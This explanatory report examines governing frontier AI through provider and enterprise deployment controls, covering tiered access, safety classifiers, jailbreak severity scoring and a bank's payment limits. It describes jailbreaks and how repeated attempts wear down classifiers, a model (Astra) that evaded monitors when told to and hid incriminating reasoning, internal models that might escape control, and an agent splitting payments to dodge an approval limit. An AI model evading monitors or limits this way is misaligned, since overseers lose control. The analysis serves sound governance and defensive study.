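# Governing AI through deployment controls by providers and enterprise buyers

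## Where AI can be controlled, and by whom

Most organisations that use an advanced AI model get it through another company, which decides who may use the model, for what, with which tools and under what monitoring. Any such limit on a finished model is a deployment control. The company that offers the model to others under its own terms is the provider, and it usually developed the model too. An enterprise buyer is an organisation that buys access to a model, or runs one itself, for its own work. It adds its own limits by choosing which models its staff may use and what those models may access inside the firm. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines almost the same two roles but calls the buyer a "deployer".

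A development rule is a legal duty that applies earlier than deployment controls and covers training, testing or securing a model, whether or not anyone sells it. Some people would rather rely on deployment controls than on development rules, even for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether that can work depends on who can stop a model and at what stage.

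A bank might buy a coding agent, an AI model connected to tools so that it can write, run and change software with little supervision. The bank wants the agent to maintain its mobile app and, later, the software that moves customers' payments. Researchers have divided the life of a model into as many as nineteen steps, but *Deployment safety*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses three: design, development and deployment. The bank is involved only in deployment.

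### From the training run to the bank

Training takes the most money and hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model in post-training, partly by rewarding outputs they want, such as code that runs. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

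The developer can halt this work at any time, and sometimes does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards) for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a more systematic proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each lab would adopt common limits based on how well its models predict text, along with other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Companies can therefore choose to restrain development privately, as well as deployment.

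Governments can also influence training. Pre-training needs so much data and so many chips that policies on either can slow it down, and rules on development can place duties directly on developers. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft, but does not require them to get permission to train.

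SB 53 defines a "frontier model" by the amount of computation used to train it, which doesn't always match the model's ability. A model qualifies if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. Some of the most capable models on sale may therefore fall outside the legal definition. From January 2027, the law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definition.

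Next the developer tests the model it has trained, and outsiders can take part, mostly by invitation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access for an outside evaluator, and METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An evaluator in this position can warn people about a model but cannot block its release. Anthropic has since set out a plan to go further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, though that access would still be the company's to grant.

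Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, including before any release. Companies often use a model that has passed its tests in this way long before any customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on the subject, predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used internally, and there are now clear cases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff make heavy use of the unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it.

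The version inside the company can also differ considerably from the one the bank will get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can execute code on company servers or launch new training runs. The developer's own managers and security staff are the ones who can limit these systems. Regulators see a little of what happens. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only when outsiders get access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes current external oversight as limited.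 The bank has no say over the internal model and may not know it exists.

A provider has the most power over a model at release. It decides whether to sell the model, to whom and on what terms, and it adds software that filters requests or blocks certain abilities. It can also delay the release. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

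How a provider releases a model affects how it can be controlled later. The provider can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, or it can publish the weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the provider. The provider can cut off the bank's agent at any time if it runs on the provider's servers, but nobody can take back weights the bank has already downloaded.

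In the United States, the government now also has a say in model releases, though it is unclear on what basis. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The arrangement is nominally voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, treats it as a licence in practice and points out that the government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it does not specify. Lower-cost open models may be exempt from the review under a plan reported by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

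Once the bank switches its agent on, someone other than the developer or a government can stop it for the first time. The bank can deny the agent access to payment code, require a person to sign off on each change, or turn the agent off. It is better placed than the provider to control the agent's daily work because it knows more about the circumstances. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, works through cases in which an agent edits a configuration or changes a service that payments depend on. The provider sees a command, while the bank knows whether the change falls inside an agreed maintenance window, whether its engineers can reverse it, and who has to approve it. Wang is promoting a particular system for recording such approvals and picked cases that suit it, but any bank would have this advantage in knowledge.

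These stages are less distinct in practice. Developers keep updating models after release, so the agent the bank tested in March may not be the one it runs in June. The developers' own tests also did not include the bank's payment system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents blur the boundaries between development, testing and operation, because tests before deployment poorly predict what an agent will do once it takes long chains of actions in real settings.

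### Law about uses, and private control of uses

People who say that AI should be governed "at the point of use" can mean two quite different things.

People who call for controls on AI may mean law or private control. A legislature could forbid banks from letting AI decide on mortgages, or allow it only with human review. That rule would bind every bank, regardless of its AI model or contracts, and a regulator or court would enforce it. Under private control, the provider's terms forbid certain uses and its software blocks some of them, while the bank's own software keeps the AI agent away from payment code. Nobody votes on these limits. They bind only the people who signed the contract or who work through that software, and the company that wrote them can change them quickly.

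People who want lawmakers to regulate uses of AI instead of models are asking for legislation, and may not trust providers at all. The claim that deployment controls could replace development rules is about private control. The two positions are easy to confuse because both leave the building of models alone, and they overlap in places. The AI Act, as Wang notes, gives deployers of high-risk systems duties of oversight, monitoring and record-keeping, and a bank subject to those duties might fulfil them with approval software it would have bought anyway.

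The phrase "private governance" can also cause confusion. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it to mean certification of AI developers by private bodies that a government authorises, which is closer to licensed auditing than to a provider's terms of service.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes three possible targets for AI law. A law can target the model, imposing duties when a model has some property, such as a given amount of computing power used in its training. It can target the use, imposing duties when someone applies any AI model to a task such as lending. Or it can target the company, imposing duties when a developer spends more than a set sum on AI research in a year. The paper favours targeting the company. SB 53 combines the model and company approaches. Its threshold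 of 10^26 operations concerns the model, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### The claim, and what has to be true for it

One claim is that private controls at deployment can replace rules on development and take effect sooner. On this view, a model causes no harm until someone uses it, and the provider and the buyer can control almost every use. Either can change a setting in an afternoon, whereas a legislature may need years. If this is right, rules on training add cost and delay to a job that contracts and software already do. The milder view that private controls are worth having alongside law depends on much weaker assumptions.

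Replacement needs at least four things:

1. Use of the model passes through a party that can act.
2. That party sees the danger.
3. It wants to act.
4. The harm comes after release.

Suppose a bank's AI agent pushes a faulty update and payments stop for a morning. The case for deployment controls looks strong here. The update went through the bank's own systems, the bank's engineers could see it, the bank loses money and customers when payments fail, and the harm came long after the model's release. No rule about training runs would have caught the fault, but a required sign-off on the update probably would have. Much of what goes wrong with AI in business is presumably like this.

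If a fraud gang uses the same model through an account with the provider, the provider can close the account. But if the model is open-weight, the gang can run it on rented machines without going through a model provider or enterprise buyer.

Danger is hard to spot because the bank and the provider each have only part of the relevant knowledge. The bank sees its own systems but not what other customers are doing, while the provider knows the model but has little idea what a given command will do inside a bank. Wang wants the buyer to have the final say on concrete actions, but accepts strong provider authority over release because a provider may notice jumps in capability, or signs of biological or cyber misuse, that no business customer could reliably observe in time. Even providers can have trouble measuring what their models can do. Axios reported that Anthropic's risk report on Model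 2 expressed less confidence than earlier ones because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' abilities.

A company's willingness to control AI depends on who bears the harm. A bank that buys an AI system will work hard to keep its own payments running, but it has less reason to worry about harm to strangers. A provider that blocks a paying customer loses revenue. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on the regulatory scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who found that firms lack independence, a weakness that matters most in monitoring. The essay finds many critiques of model-centred rules compelling, but it would still have deployers assess only the risks of their own use cases, and not systemic risks, which spread across a whole society. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer are optimistic that even small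 countries can enforce rules on businesses that deploy AI within their borders, but they also accept that deployers cannot reduce some risks of general-purpose models.

The hardest assumption to notice in the bank's case is that harm happens after a model's release, because the bank can observe only what happens after that point. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and only deployment necessarily involves a customer. A thief could copy the weights from the developer's servers before release. A model used inside the company, with fewer safeguards and more permissions than any customer's version, could escape the developer's control. Kwon and Casper add a slower effect, in which developers use internal models to build the next ones, so decisions that no outsider sees determine what is later sold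 and how soon. The bank's approval rules, however strict, would not affect any of this.

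## How providers control access to their models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave a few dozen organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic has since released a heavily restricted public version and created a way for outsiders to apply for the less restricted one. Requests to these models are now subject to nearly every control a provider can apply.

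### One model, sold in two versions

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its skill at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to break into it. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the company's earlier model Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Willison (2026), a software developer, writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but that the caution was probably warranted here. Willison also checked one of Anthropic's examples, a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and found the fix, dated March 2026, surrounded by code about as old as the flaw. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had begun to say that AI-written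 bug reports, once mostly junk, were now often good.

Glasswing's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic contributed $100 million in usage credits to the programme. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) said AWS staff would contact organisations on the allow-list. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported about 50 initial participants and the addition of 150 more in June, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies.

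When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that going further would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It was hard to make the safeguards both strong and precise. But a week later Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, largely by giving up precision. It tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

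Under tiered access, a provider gives vetted customers abilities that it blocks for everyone else. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it launched on the same day and which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and anyone can buy it. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the current versions keep this design and cost the same.

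### Accounts, vetting and terms of use

Most customers face lighter account checks than a bank would apply. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the service documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four authenticate the account behind a request and keep logs that trace back to it, but Ansari does not count this as the full "know your customer" check that financial regulators require. OpenAI moves customers into higher usage tiers largely based on how much they have paid, from $5 for the lowest paid tier to $1,000 for the highest. For certain features, Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie, and it may ban accounts that fail the check, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

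Vetting for the restricted models is stricter, but Anthropic has gradually let more organisations apply. Its Cyber Verification Program originally relaxed the safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In August 2026 the company said it would extend the programme to Mythos-class models, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now says that security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2. Life scientists can apply through a parallel programme. An organisation that had to wait for an invitation in April can apply in December, though Anthropic still decides who gets access.

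Anthropic also offers customers some of Claude Mythos 5's abilities without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. A user who receives only a finished product, such as a patch, has much less opportunity to do so. For example, a bank with an enterprise plan can use a tool called Claude Security to scan its payment software with Mythos and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The bank's engineers cannot then ask Mythos to write an exploit for one of the flaws, and a person must approve every patch. A list of flaws would also be useful to an attacker, so the arrangement presumably depends on customers scanning only code they own, as Anthropic intends.

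OpenAI gave more people access from the start. It describes its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a framework based on identity and trust, in which users who pass stricter checks get a model that will do more. In April, while Anthropic was admitting about 40 organisations, OpenAI offered a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to users who passed the highest level of verification. By August its Daybreak programme for defenders had two tiers, described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the software filters around a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. Individuals can apply as well as organisations. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires legal attestations and monitors their activity. Since 1 September, individual accounts have also needed a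 hardware security key.

The two companies' approaches to access have since become more similar. OpenAI also lets approved security firms build its cyber models into their own products, much as Anthropic does. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched the model in September, Daybreak participants got it first and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI still kept the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

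Tiered access gives providers a good deal of power over another industry, cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A firm that a provider turns away has to compete with rivals that have a better tool. This seems hard to avoid under tiered access, since someone has to decide which firms qualify, but if a public body licensed access, firms could at least expect published criteria.

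Once customers have an account, they must follow the provider's usage policy, a contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses. The policy binds trusted customers too. OpenAI tells members of its trusted-access programme that they still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation. A contract does not stop a request from reaching the model, and someone planning a break-in can still accept the terms. The policy is mainly useful for showing honest customers the limits and giving the provider grounds to act against customers who break them.

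It also contains distinctions that software cannot detect from the request alone. The bank may ask its coding agent to probe the bank's own payment system but needs permission before asking it to probe a supplier's, and the two requests could be worded identically.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers also use post-training to teach models to decline certain requests, and these trained refusals can matter more than the software around the model. OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to requests for advanced security work, such as getting around a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol was still trained to refuse these requests, and OpenAI had to train a different model to change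 that.

Users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for other controls to handle. OpenAI also varies refusals by account, so Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users the company judges to be higher risk.

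Safety classifiers work alongside the refusals. These smaller AI systems check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Some of OpenAI's classifiers examine the main model's internal activity as well as the text. Customers' control over these filters varies by provider. Ansari found that Google lets customers adjust the threshold for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, but not the filter for child sexual abuse material. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure. Anthropic runs its own filter on its servers, and customers see only that a request has been refused.

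Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains where to set a classifier's threshold. Cybersecurity requests range from ordinary debugging, which is safe, to building a chain of exploits, which is dangerous. In between are ambiguous requests, such as finding a vulnerability, which a defender or an attacker might make. Anthropic blocks the dangerous and ambiguous requests. It also deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin.

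The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier mistakes for slightly safer ones. It also protects against weak jailbreaks, because a user who gets just past the classifier will usually have unlocked something within the margin, which is unlikely to do damage. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected the resulting refusals to frustrate people.

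*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model blocked almost every biology question at launch, which became a running joke. Anthropic was cautious because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons, and because safe and unsafe biology are hard to separate. For example, researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to stop. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules that its classifier applies. In August it reported that biology blocks had fallen by about 85%, with virology and toxicology still blocked.

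*Behold Mythos!* also lists chemistry and distillation among the subjects Anthropic blocks in Fable, and notes that Fable deliberately gives worse answers about how to build cutting-edge AI. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Blocking it keeps dangerous abilities from spreading to models with fewer safeguards, and it also protects Anthropic from cheap competitors. When a control serves both customers' safety and the provider's business, an outsider may not be able to tell which mattered more.

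### What the error rates mean

Even a very good classifier raises mostly false alarms, because dangerous requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, customers send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks or flags 0.5% of the rest. It misses one harmful request and raises 99 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 500 is real.

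If staff spent a minute on each alarm, checking them all would take more than 800 hours, so the provider has to let software act on most alarms without human review. Narrowing the margin would reduce false positives, but the provider would then miss more harmful requests, and a single miss in biology or cybersecurity might do far more harm than annoying thousands of customers.

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most users never ask about security or biology, so the rate is likely higher for cyber defenders, who ask about security all day. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates at all the leading labs, which is a large part of why the verification programmes exist.

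A fallback model reduces the harm from false positives. When a classifier stops a request, Fable passes it to a less capable model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Someone with a harmless question still gets a decent answer, so Anthropic can set the classifier to err on the side of caution. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The fallback does not always work smoothly, though. Constantin mentions users whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task. For an agent halfway through changing a bank's software, that could be worse than a refusal at the start.

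The fallback also works only if the weaker model can't do much harm, and weaker models are improving quickly. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. An ordinary model has outscored one that was recently too risky to sell openly, and it now needs serious safeguards of its own.

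### Ranking jailbreaks

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, so it classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

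In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic classed this as minor. Every other model it tested on the same tasks could produce the same demonstration, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging. The bank's developers would have noticed their agent switching to a weaker model more often.

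Developers and governments had no agreed way to say how serious such a finding was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started to draft one. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
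| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of targets | The same technique works for many targets or methods of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

The first two rows describe what an attacker gains, and the others describe how soon that could become a problem in practice. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic would begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. OpenAI says it too is working with industry partners on a common rating.

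A shared scale would help, if only because government officials and company engineers could then argue about the same thing. But the scores will change over time. Discoverability rises sharply once someone posts the technique, and capability gain falls as weaker models catch up, even though the jailbroken model is as dangerous as before. The June draft also has no rule for combining the four scores, so people could agree on all four and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model. The company doing the scoring will also often be the one that loses money if the score is high.

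### Watching accounts over time

An attacker can keep trying to get past a classifier that evaluates each exchange separately. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%.

Rate limits do little to stop an attacker from making repeated attempts. Ansari records that Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute, enough for 100 attempts in two minutes. Linking the attempts to one another helps more. If the provider closes an account after ten attempts, the chance of success on that account drops to about 10%, and the attacker needs a new account to continue. Identity checks matter here because they determine how hard a new account is to get.

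However, the provider can't judge an account by its number of flags alone, because at the false-positive rate in the earlier example, a customer who sends 2,000 harmless requests a month would also collect about ten. It has to look at what share of the account's requests are flagged, what those requests are about, and how they develop from one to the next. The 63% figure is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent. An attacker may learn from each refusal, or may send near-copies that all fail for the same reason.

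Anthropic already analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, and OpenAI has widened its monitoring of high-risk users to catch abuse spread across several conversations. This work requires them to keep records. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 under a special arrangement for certain advanced models. Anthropic requires 30 days for Mythos by default, which is a problem for customers who want zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. Anthropic plans to address this by running automated checks on records that stay in the customer's own systems.

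Since Astra, OpenAI has also monitored the model's own conduct while customers use it. Classifiers examine its reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stop it if it appears to be doing something unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action, but for companies using the API, the task stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. In other tests, Astra respected security limits more than its predecessor did, so there may be less misconduct for the monitors to detect, even though they detect it less reliably.

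When monitoring detects a problem, the provider can respond in stages. Ansari lists Anthropic's documented steps as slowing an account down, suspending it or terminating it. Suspension hurts a vetted company far more than someone with a disposable account, who may be back the same day. A mistaken suspension also harms honest customers most, since a bank whose agent maintains its payment software can't easily switch providers at short notice.

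A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when a US order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Withdrawal is quick, but it cuts off ordinary customers too, so it is a poor response to anything but an emergency.

### How well the safeguards hold

Before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak, Quartz reports. A further programme, which invited outsiders to look for bypasses, ran for more than 1,000 hours with the same result, according to SecurityWeek. After the Amazon report, researchers from the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed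 that both were extraordinarily strong.

These results are encouraging, but the public learned of them through Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in them. They are also narrow in scope. Failing to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours suggests that finding one takes a lot of work, but it doesn't show what share of harmful requests get through, and it didn't rule out the narrower bypass that Amazon found. The US government knew of that bypass by 12 June, three days after the launch.

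Independent testing also depends on the provider's goodwill. OpenAI gave both CAISI and AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to examine its abilities and safeguards. But Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic's June promise of expanded early access was to the US government.

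Ansari examined more broadly which controls on a running model a regulator could rely on. The survey covers twenty mechanisms in three groups. Monitoring mechanisms produce evidence about what a model is doing, verification mechanisms give grounds to trust that evidence, and enforcement mechanisms restrict what the model does. Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using academic work and the providers' documentation from May 2026. Fifteen have a technical basis that at least one major provider already runs in production.

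| Group | Technical basis in production | Not yet |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting usage per request; counting hidden reasoning and stored text; tracking which region serves a request; account identity and request tracing | Classifying workloads from the model's internal activity; measuring energy and cost per request |
| Verification | Signed records of tool use; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved sources; access to the model's written reasoning | Proof that a model ran inside secure hardware; mathematical proofs of a computation; hardware certificates for each answer |
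| Enforcement | Access control by customer; output filtering; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; isolation of tools; an off-switch | None |

All seven enforcement mechanisms are in production, but verification is less developed. A provider can readily block a request but has more trouble proving to an outsider that it did. A mechanism is rated "currently deployable" if its technical parts exist, even if they would not satisfy a regulator. A report of a capability test counts, for example, although nobody outside the provider may be able to confirm it. One person assigned all twenty ratings, and a second person checked seven of them. The two agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two, which is reasonable agreement on a small sample.

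Ansari then tested the mechanisms against twelve kinds of opponent, combining three levels of ability with four roles: the developer of a model, the organisation that runs it, the person who uses it, and someone who retrains it or builds new software around it. Output filtering, the category that includes Fable's classifiers, was adequate in two cases, partly adequate in five and inadequate in five. No mechanism was adequate in more than five cases. Overall, the controls work when the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium ability. Retraining can remove the protections inside a model, though those on the provider's platform may survive.

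None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state would own the servers, keep the logs and operate the filters, so it could switch any of them off or falsify what they record.

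## How enterprise buyers control the AI they use

A bank that buys access to a model mostly has to accept the provider's filters and terms as they are. It adds its own controls by choosing the vendor, negotiating a contract, deciding what the model may access, having staff approve important actions, keeping logs, and being able to switch the system off. The bank can check some of this itself but has to take the rest on trust.

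Suppose the bank adds a second agent to the one that writes its software. The new agent reads and pays about 400 supplier invoices a day. It handles the bank's own money, so the bank has a strong incentive to control it well.

### Choosing a vendor

Before buying, the bank can read what each provider publishes, send it questions, and try the model on real work. The bank fully controls only the trial. It could give the agent 500 old invoices for which it already knows the right payments. If the agent gets all 500 right, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar invoices is below 0.6% (by a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials). At 400 invoices a day, the agent could still average more than two errors a day. A trial on old, mostly genuine invoices also doesn't test how the agent handles a forged one.

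The bank has to trust the provider about nearly everything that happened before the sale. It can't inspect the training or repeat the provider's tests for dangerous abilities. Outside evaluators help, but the provider may keep the evaluators' best evidence out of the published version, as Anthropic did with METR's. A bank that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could examine and freeze the model, but would have to supply all the safeguards itself.

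### What a contract can secure

A careful buyer asks for audit rights, notice of changes to the model, reports of incidents, compensation for losses and a workable way to leave. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to provide for help during incidents and, for important functions, audits and an orderly exit. A buyer the size of the Pentagon can bargain for more, but a mid-sized bank will mostly get the provider's standard terms.

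**Audit.** The bank or its auditor can check how the provider stores the bank's data and who has access to it. Large providers usually prefer to hand over a report from an auditor they hired. Neither audit can establish that the model will work well on next month's invoices, because no one has a reliable method for that.

**Notice of changes.** Providers often let customers stay on a dated version of a model and warn them before retiring it. The model then stays the same, but the filters around it may still change. When Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after Amazon's report, routine coding requests began to trigger it more often, though the model had not changed. The bank can catch some unannounced changes by rerunning its 500 test invoices every week.

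**Incident reports.** A provider may see criminals trying a new trick on other customers' agents before anyone tries it on the bank's. The contract can require the provider to warn the bank within, for example, a day. But the bank can't tell whether the provider is keeping this promise, because hearing nothing could mean either that there were no incidents or that the provider didn't report them.

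**Liability.** Software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. If a bank pays $200,000 a year for a model and an agent running on it misdirects $3 million, such a cap would leave the bank with $2.8 million of the loss, even if it could prove that the provider was at fault.

**Exit.** The right to leave a provider is little use if no other model can do the work. In a survey of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) found that organisations which had kept their models replaceable early on reported a 10% higher return on their AI investment, though well-run companies may simply be more likely both to keep models replaceable and to earn higher returns. Dalton Gouws, who runs IT at VWG UK, argues for keeping models "plug-and-play" because nobody knows which AI companies will win. The bank would still have to repeat its trial on any replacement, because a new model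 makes different mistakes.

### Permissions and a payment limit

The bank has the firmest control over permissions, because its own systems can enforce them. It might let the agent read invoices, look up suppliers and draft payments, but not add a supplier or change an account number. If the payment system rejects everything else, these limits hold even when the model attempts a forbidden action, whereas limits written only into the agent's instructions depend on the model following them.

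Suppose the bank's agent may draft any payment but needs an employee's approval to send more than $1,000. If it misreads an invoice for $4,800 as $48,000, the payment system holds the draft, the employee catches the error by comparing it with the invoice, and the bank loses nothing. If the agent gets a small payment wrong, the bank loses at most $1,000, so the limit works very well for single mistakes.

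A rule that requires human approval for payments above a set limit doesn't stop an agent from making many smaller ones. If the limit is above $900, an agent stuck in a loop could pay the same $900 invoice 200 times, sending out $180,000 without approval. It could also pay a $4,500 bill in five equal parts. This needn't involve malice, since splitting the bill is an obvious way to finish the task when the limit blocks a single payment.

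The bank therefore also needs limits on totals. If it caps the agent's unapproved payments at $100,000 a day, the most it can lose this way is $100,000 times the number of days before someone notices. Noticing in one day instead of five saves as much as cutting the cap by 80%, and is probably less disruptive, since a lower cap could block honest payments. A cap of $2,000 per supplier per day would stop the loop after two payments, though a bill split across several days would still get through. The caps also have to apply to all copies of the agent combined, because ten copies with separate caps could lose ten times as much.

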